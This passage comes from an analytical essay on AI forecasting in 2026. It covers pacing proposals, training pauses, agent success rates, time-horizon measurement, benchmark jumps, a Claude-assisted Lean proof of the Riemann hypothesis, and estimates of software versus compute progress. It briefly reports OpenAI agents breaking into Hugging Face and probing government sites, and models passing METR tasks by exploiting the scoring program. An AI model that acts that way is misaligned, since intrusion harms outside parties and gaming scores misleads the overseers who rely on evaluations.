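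In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down to gain an extra year or two. His plan calls for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Having evaluators doesn't in itself slow research, so any extra time depends on coordination between companies and global cooperation.

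If transformative AI is as near as Amodei's worries imply, his timing fits Christiano's argument, because research effort has less time to grow before that point. The risk is that chips keep accumulating during the slowdown. If the companies slowed down for two years and then dropped all limits, they would have much more computing power than when they began and could quickly make up part of the lost progress. An agreement that also limited how fast they caught up would preserve more of the time gained.

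Some companies stopped training for short periods in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in late September and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

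These pauses are good evidence that leading companies will interrupt training for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks. But we can't infer from them how much later transformative AI will arrive. Each company stopped only part of its work, its rivals were free to continue, and chipmakers had no reason to slow down. A delay at one company may not delay the field at all if another company reaches the same level first.

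The effect would also be hard to see in the data. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. That estimate covers a year that includes Anthropic's own pause, and nobody outside the company knows how fast the models would have improved without it.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's next models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet by early December it had GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have made up the lost time, or GPT-6.2 may have come weeks later than it would have without the pause. The company could help settle this by publishing its pre-pause schedule.

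## The case that present gains say little about transformative AI

Christiano discounts today's gains but still counts them as steps toward transformative AI, which other critics doubt. Some think current methods lack something essential, so better versions of them won't lead to transformative AI. Others think test scores greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. Either argument can be right without the other. A model might do everything its scores suggest and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job, or it might do poorly at real work for reasons developers can soon fix.

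### What current methods may lack

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that systems trained on text don't learn enough about the physical world to plan in it. The French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) that he does not consider large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, improving these models doesn't by itself bring it closer. Better models could still bring transformative AI closer, because AI that falls short of people in some respects might change the economy as much as steam power did.

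In 2025 some forecasters argued more specifically that language models had reached most of their general reasoning ability by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and had since learned only to apply it to harder puzzles in more subjects. They predicted that with further training, models would become reliable tools in fixed settings but fail outside them, and that their skill wouldn't spread far beyond fields where answers are easy to check. They expected the missing breakthroughs to take until the 2030s or longer.

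Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, became more sceptical because of the training material AI developers were buying. They paid doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also commissioned close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on, and recordings of people carrying out common tasks. Millidge compared this with the expert systems of earlier decades, which encoded specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. He reasoned that if models still need so many examples of each skill, they probably lack the core learning ability an AGI must have. Teaching them every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he thought it unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

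Millidge's evidential argument is unusual because improving models made his timeline slightly longer, as he learned how much human labour each improvement had taken. He says he relied on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He also thinks better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress, a claim a later section examines.

The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that buying examples is a good way to improve a product now, but a company that can buy a skill cheaply has little reason to find out whether its model could learn that skill without the examples. People also learn professions from material that experts prepare, such as textbooks and exams, and from years of supervised practice. They need far fewer examples than a model does, so Millidge's point still partly holds, but the difference may be one of degree.

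An ability that seems to need a single breakthrough might instead come from many small improvements. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants had cut the training time 15-fold by early 2025 through 21 separate changes. But the contest measures how fast people can train a model to a fixed standard, so it can't show that small changes add up to a new kind of ability.

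Even if current methods lack something essential, today's gains could help researchers find it sooner. Developers have concentrated on training models in programming and AI research, and may make them good enough at both to speed up the search. Better models also attract money, some of which pays for research into other methods. But success with language models may draw researchers away from the approach that would work, as Conjecture thought GPT-3 did. So the missing-ingredient argument weakens the claim that current gains shorten timelines, but doesn't refute it.

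### How agents do at real research work

The second argument is easier to test, because AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's latest estimates of how often agents complete these tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

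Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

In September, OpenAI announced in the earlier edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the announcement, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. But an outsider who read only the announcement would greatly overestimate what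 the agents can do unaided.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' figures for the 80% time horizon with estimates based on benchmarks. For those estimates, he used a rule of thumb that this horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark estimates in the table below are his internal figures multiplied by his ratios.

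| Company | Horizon in internal work, at 80% success | Estimate from benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | about 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario had overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

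Part of the gap comes from timing different people. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the work, that factor of ten would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3-fold. Naam knew of this difference but thought the gaps were too large for it to explain. He is right that some gap remains, but it could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 33-fold. The benchmark figures are also projections from another index, because METR didn't test these systems on these tasks.

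### Whether the gap is growing

If the horizons on benchmarks and in real work both double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap between them would delay a forecast by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

We can check this roughly with OpenAI's four percentages. In its simplest form, the curve that METR fits to success rates is

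ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the success rate, t is the task length in hours, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If we treat the shorter tasks as taking 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7, the curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

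The horizon in real work doubled almost as fast as the benchmark horizon when measured at 50% success, but hardly changed at 80%. Agents got much better at tasks of several hours, but on this curve they remained unreliable on short ones. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on the success rate he chose, and anyone who needs agents to work unsupervised has good reason to choose 80%.

The 80% row is fragile, though, because it estimates success on tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of several hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and the doubling time would fall to about six months. Naam's estimate deserves more trust than this one because he used OpenAI's fuller monthly figures. Google published figures for only one period, so all the evidence of a growing gap comes from one company.

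Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to hand over work that suits agents, but understate it if they began delegating harder tasks as the agents improved.

### Faults of the time-horizon measure

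Some criticism of time horizons concerns how people interpret them. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish much faster. The METR researcher Joel Becker explained this in a conference talk that AI Engineer summarises, and he also described a more serious problem. As horizons keep doubling, evaluators need longer tasks, and they may not have time to build and check them before the next models arrive.

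METR ran into this problem in 2026, warning in May that measured time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If only a few tasks are that long, a model's result on one or two of them can change its measured horizon a lot. METR had added longer tasks by November, but Kinniment and colleagues still wrote in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

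Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting the program that scores it. In June METR got three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. No counting rule is clearly correct, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly.

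Automatic scoring also limits which tasks evaluators can include. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a research plan was worth following. Naam thinks this biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from ordinary work, even in computer science. Such a bias can make models look more capable than they are, but another flaw may have made their time horizons too short in METR's original study. METR gave people at most eight hours per task and averaged only the times of those who succeeded. This excluded the slowest workers, so the hardest tasks may look shorter than they are.

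In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected that the best-known time horizons use a 50% success rate, which he called a low bar, and pointed out that there was no data at 95% or 99%. Higher reliability matters a lot in jobs with many steps. An agent that must get ten steps right and can't correct mistakes succeeds 11% of the time at 80% reliability per step and 90% of the time at 99%.

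Reliability matters less when answers are easy to check. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 94% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four independent attempts, and a checker can pick it out. This is one reason to expect faster gains in programming and mathematics than in most office work. Marcus expected the techniques behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos to work best in those two fields, where software can verify results, and saw no evidence that Mythos was an important step toward broad superintelligence.

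### Benchmarks that fell within months

Sceptics have often picked tests that were supposed to be hard for current methods, and recent models have passed some of them very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is an important case because it tests learning. Players must work out the rules of small game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

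FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. But the corrections can't plausibly account for most of a rise that large.

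These results count against predictions that current methods would stall on such tests, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar work. Once a benchmark exists, developers can train on similar problems, so a high score may reflect practice with the format. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Epoch has begun to review common ones and that some have severe problems. Sceptics can fairly say that passing a test does not prove general ability, but if they say this only after a model passes, they leave no prediction to check.

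### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Research mathematics avoids some of these problems, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. Early claims were poor, however. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

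The claim of November 2026 has held up much better. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found while working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

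A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. They made four checks:

- The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was the library's statement and not a similar-looking one.
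- Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Together these checks make an error very unlikely. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, though Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

Mathematicians do not yet understand why the proof works. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but expected that reaching human understanding would be arduous. The institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may help mathematicians understand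 it.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose to build on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the argument needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts. Anthropic reported that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the function it concerns. The different outcomes may be due to Alpöge's guidance or to improvements in the model.

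The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. That goes too far, because a human chose the proof's starting point. Still, the proof is strong evidence against the view that language models only rearrange what experts have taught them, since no expert could have supplied worked examples of the missing steps.

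It does much less to answer the forecasters of 2025, who predicted that models' skill wouldn't spread far beyond fields where work is easy to check. In Lean, a model can try an argument, fail and try again without a human reading any of it. Most work has no such checker, and there is less evidence that models produce original ideas there. Infobae reports that when OpenAI's researchers named the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's initial training, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. These are recollections from one company's researchers, but they fit a pattern in which models take longer to produce original ideas in fields where their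 work can't be checked automatically.

### Observations that would separate the sides

In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin counts the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes the best attempts to measure it so far, including simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. Such experiments make agents deal with suppliers, staff and government paperwork, where performance can't be scored automatically, but a single café isn't enough to establish a trend.

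A company could test for a missing ingredient by putting a model in an unfamiliar job for three months, without expert-made examples, an automatic checker or further training by its developer. Millidge's argument would be much weaker if the model learned from its mistakes and did the job much better in the third month than in the first. It would be stronger if each new job still required another large purchase of examples, no matter how much benchmark scores had risen.

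OpenAI could test whether scores overstate ability by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks from OpenAI researchers and having people judge the results. Suppose agents now manage 16-minute tasks at 80% success. If that horizon doubles every four months, as the benchmark horizon did, it will exceed two hours by October 2027. If it doubles every 19 months, it will be about 25 minutes by then.

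## How much past progress came from compute and how much from software

Forecasters care how much past progress came from compute and how much from software because companies can't raise their spending on chips at the recent pace forever. If most of it came from compute, extrapolating past gains makes transformative AI look nearer than it is, whereas progress that came mostly from software could stay fast for years after spending levels off.

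### Software progress as a residual

Researchers measure software progress indirectly. They estimate how much training compute has grown, work out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and credit software with the rest. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output left over after accounting for extra workers and machines. This remainder also includes any errors in the other measurements. For example, if researchers overestimate the compute used to train a new model, they will give its software too little credit.

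Effective compute is A × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. Software progress is the increase in ln(effective compute) minus the increase in ln T. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. Their example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. This measure is narrow, because GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards and matching its loss doesn't capture progress in later stages of training or in useful skills.

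The calculation is harder for modern models because researchers see test scores rather than effective compute. To convert a higher score into compute, they must work out how much compute the old software would have needed to reach it.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The most direct method is to fix the score and follow the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a capability score that they fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ECI uses the same approach with different units. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They followed these steps:

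1. Choose a narrow band of scores, such as 0.8 to 1.1.
2. Find the earliest model in the band that has an estimate of its training compute.
3. Among the later models in the band, keep each one that used less compute than every model before it.
4. If at least three models remain, fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

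In the ten bands with enough models, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave a factor of 300 and the one from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10, although the two overlap by two-thirds. Progress can't really have differed that much between them, so the result must depend on which few models happened to fall inside each band. Ho and colleagues considered the method quite unreliable.

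Comparing a single pair of models can give a very misleading estimate of software progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of software progress implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. But the two companies had been using different software all along, so OpenAI didn't discover the entire fivefold saving in that month.

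Epoch AI applied a variant of this method to gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, the pair with equal training compute described in the first section. It used the scores of older GPT models on the MMLU exam to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The resulting estimate is software progress of 2 to 5 times a year, but it rests on one exam and one company's models.

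### Regressing capability on compute and date

A regression can use all the models at once. In its simplest form it is

C = k × ln T + b × (years since the first model)

where C is the capability score, k is the gain from raising ln T by one with the software unchanged, and b is the yearly gain with compute unchanged. To get a gain of b from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln T by b/k. A year of software progress is therefore worth multiplying compute by

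exp(b / k)

Ho and colleagues fitted this regression and got a factor of about 20 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 40. But they preferred to estimate k separately, because compute and date rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

The main estimate uses three families of language models from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models with the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute, so differences in score within a family should be due to compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

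With k fixed, they calculated each model's software quality as its score minus k × ln T. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the training compute of a distilled model doesn't include what the larger one used. Among the remaining frontier models, software quality rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly rate of software progress is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

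The rate depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different, and trusted that result less, but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also estimated k from all the models together, whatever their software, and got 0.22, which gives a rate of 2.7 times a year. That k is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to have newer software.

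A simplified case shows why the data can't determine how much progress came from compute and how much from software. Suppose frontier developers use exactly five times as much compute each year, and the best score rises by 0.55 a year, the trend Ho and colleagues found. Then any k and b that satisfy k × ln 5 + b = 0.55 fit the data perfectly. The next table uses three of their values for k.

| Value of k | Yearly gain from software (b) | Software progress per year | Software's share of the gain |
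|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.36 | 20 times | 65% |
| 0.168 (three-family average) | 0.28 | 5.3 times | 51% |
| 0.22 (all models together) | 0.20 | 2.4 times | 36% |

All three rows describe the same history of frontier models. Real data are less uniform, since some developers train small models with new software, but much of the disagreement between published estimates could come from k alone. Measuring k precisely would require training models of several sizes with a current frontier recipe and publishing the scores, which researchers outside the companies can't afford at the largest sizes.

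### The published estimates

Anson Ho, lead author on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, collected the main estimates in the Epoch AI post. The earliest is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which he and other colleagues published in 2024. Two more followed in 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The last row of the table is Ho's own judgement.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Interval | Method |
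|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | Regression and fixed score |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | Fixed score, adjusted by judgement |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main) | 6 times | 1 to 50 (95%, across families) | Compute slopes within families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (check) | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) | Simple regression |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (check) | 10 times | 2 to 400 (full range) | Fixed score |
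| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) | Regression |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | Judgement |

Scher's fixed-score calculations had a median of 16, which he raised to 20 after considering other evidence. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues give Whitfill's estimate as 3.5 rather than 3. They also cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that puts progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier ones. The next section covers the experiments behind those figures.

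Ho argues that software progress of several-fold a year is probably right because different methods are all consistent with it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the methods draw on much the same public models, benchmarks and guesses about compute, and an error in the shared data would affect all of them. He admits that his own figure of 10 might change from one day to the next.

The rate of software progress may also have changed over time, in which case an early estimate of 3 times a year and a recent one of 10 could both be right. Ho and colleagues found that the best scores rose by 0.352 a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, software progress would have jumped from about 1.6 times a year to 12. But this one break in the data is weak evidence of a jump, because their test for an acceleration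 also detected one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

### Software's share of the growth

To turn a yearly rate into a share, we need to know how fast training compute grows. In the next table, we assume it grows fivefold a year and calculate the shares from logarithms, as in the first section. The last two columns show how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take.

| Software progress per year | Software's share | Thousandfold gain if compute grows fivefold a year | Thousandfold gain if compute stops growing |
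|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 3.0 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 41% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 53% | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 59% | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 50 times | 71% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Software's share of the growth varies less than its rate of progress. The share ranges from roughly a third to two-thirds over Ho's whole interval of 2 to 50 times a year. The last column matters more for a forecast. If compute stops growing, the thousandfold gain takes ten years at the low end of the interval and less than two at the high end. These figures assume that software progress would continue at the same pace, which Erdil disputes.

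Fivefold annual growth in compute is roughly consistent with the *Rosetta Stone* results. The best score rose by 0.55 a year, and software contributed about 0.30 of that. If compute produced the other 0.25, it must have grown about 4.5-fold a year. This is only a rough check, because the two trends come from slightly different sets of models.

Training compute may have grown more slowly in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and training compute can grow faster than that only if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the rate that ryan_greenblatt thought possible, software's share of progress rises to 47% if software efficiency grows 3-fold a year and 65% if it grows 10-fold. Ho observes that models improved over the year before his post without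 much growth in training compute. In a year with no such growth, software's share under this method would be 100%.

A software share of 59%, even if correct as accounting, doesn't mean that 59% of the progress would have happened without more chips. The calculation counts only the compute used in final training runs as compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest. Those experiments produce better software, so if OpenAI doubles its chips and uses all the new ones for experiments, any resulting improvement appears as software progress.

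### Differences between companies

Ho's 2024 model assumed that software quality depends only on the date, as if every company had equally good methods at any given time. He now calls this clearly false. Whitfill argues that such an assumption can bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than Ho estimated.

The bias can arise when companies' software differs in efficiency. Suppose one company reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, and another reaches it with 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. The compute needed seems to have fallen tenfold in a year. But if the second company's software was already three times as efficient as the first's at the start, real progress was only about 3.3-fold. Software progress can also look too slow if the companies with the best software train the largest models, because a regression then attributes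 gains from their software to compute, which makes k too high.

If Whitfill's ninefold error applied in full to an estimated rate of 3 times a year, the logarithm of software efficiency would grow a ninth as fast. Efficiency would then rise by only about 13% a year, and software's share would fall from 41% to 7%. This is an extreme case, and it fits poorly with the 2- to 5-fold rate for gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, both OpenAI models. Still, it shows that the published intervals are too narrow, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

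### Secret compute and tuning to tests

After pretraining, developers train models further, including with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. This post-training has become much more important since 2024, but companies publish so little about the compute it uses that outsiders can't reliably estimate the trend. The available figures are rough. Epoch AI lists a gain of about tenfold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, and an informal estimate of a threefold gain per year, which Anthropic gave without explanation.

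The missing data can bias estimates in either direction. A study that measures only pretraining understates software progress because it misses improvements in later stages. If a study uses the scores of finished models but counts only their pretraining compute, it overstates software progress, since some of the gains came from computation after pretraining.

Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Tuning would affect the estimate of software progress only if it had increased over time. If the whole 0.12 built up over two years, the yearly gain from software would fall from about 0.30 to 0.24, and the main estimate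 from sixfold a year to fourfold. Tuning could therefore account for part of the measured progress, but probably not most of it.

### What OpenAI's pretraining figures add

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the loss described in the first section. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

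These figures avoid two of the problems with public estimates. All the models come from one company, so differences between companies can't distort the trend, and it is hard to tune a model to a private test set by accident. But a model's loss also depends on how it divides text into pieces. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the possibility that OpenAI changed this division between models, which could change the figures without any real improvement.

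The series also doesn't show how much progress came from compute and how much from software, because OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of each model. Even the total gain in effective compute is unknown, because it depends on the floor below which no model's loss can fall, and Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know what that floor is. Under the scaling law from the first section, with the same illustrative α of 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to a 37-fold gain in effective compute if the floor is 0, about 280-fold if it is 0.3, and about 9,000-fold if it is 0.5.

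The most useful evidence came from Anthropic's reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
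|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the same index before October 2025. At that rate, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress, and it came with almost no improvement in pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. An estimate of software progress based on pretraining alone would miss these gains. But we can't credit them entirely to software, because reinforcement learning uses compute that neither company has disclosed.

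Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models, leaving the company's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, but it doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute.

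The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the change in the underlying pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. If so, the earlier line was unusually flat and the later one unusually steep, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the long-run pace than either. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year, which is only about twice the earlier rate. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but the explanation requires no sudden increase in how fast researchers find new ideas.

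The most informative disclosure about compute also comes from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. The *Rosetta Stone* data from 2025 included several models with estimates above 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the best models of 2026 apparently needed less training compute than the largest models of the year before. This fits METR's view, quoted in stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

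If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, they have also underestimated software progress. For example, if a dataset lists a new model at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 10²⁶, the estimate of software progress misses a threefold gain in efficiency. If that error built up over two years, correcting it would raise the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate from 6× a year to about 10×. McCandlish gave only an upper limit for most models, so nobody outside Anthropic can make the correction properly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish the training compute of their models since 2024.

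## Whether software progress comes from new algorithms, better data or larger scale

Software progress, as measured in the previous section, is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. The figure would be the same whether researchers had steadily found better algorithms, improved their data, or made one good discovery years ago that helps more with every larger training run. The difference matters for forecasts because the benefit of a discovery that depends on scale stops increasing when training runs stop growing.

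### Retraining old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and others (2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with old and new components, using roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

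They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one part at a time for an older or simpler version.

| Newer method | What it affects | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | Keeps values inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each adjustment during training | 1.67 times |
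| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU | The function that each unit applies to its input | 1.17 times |
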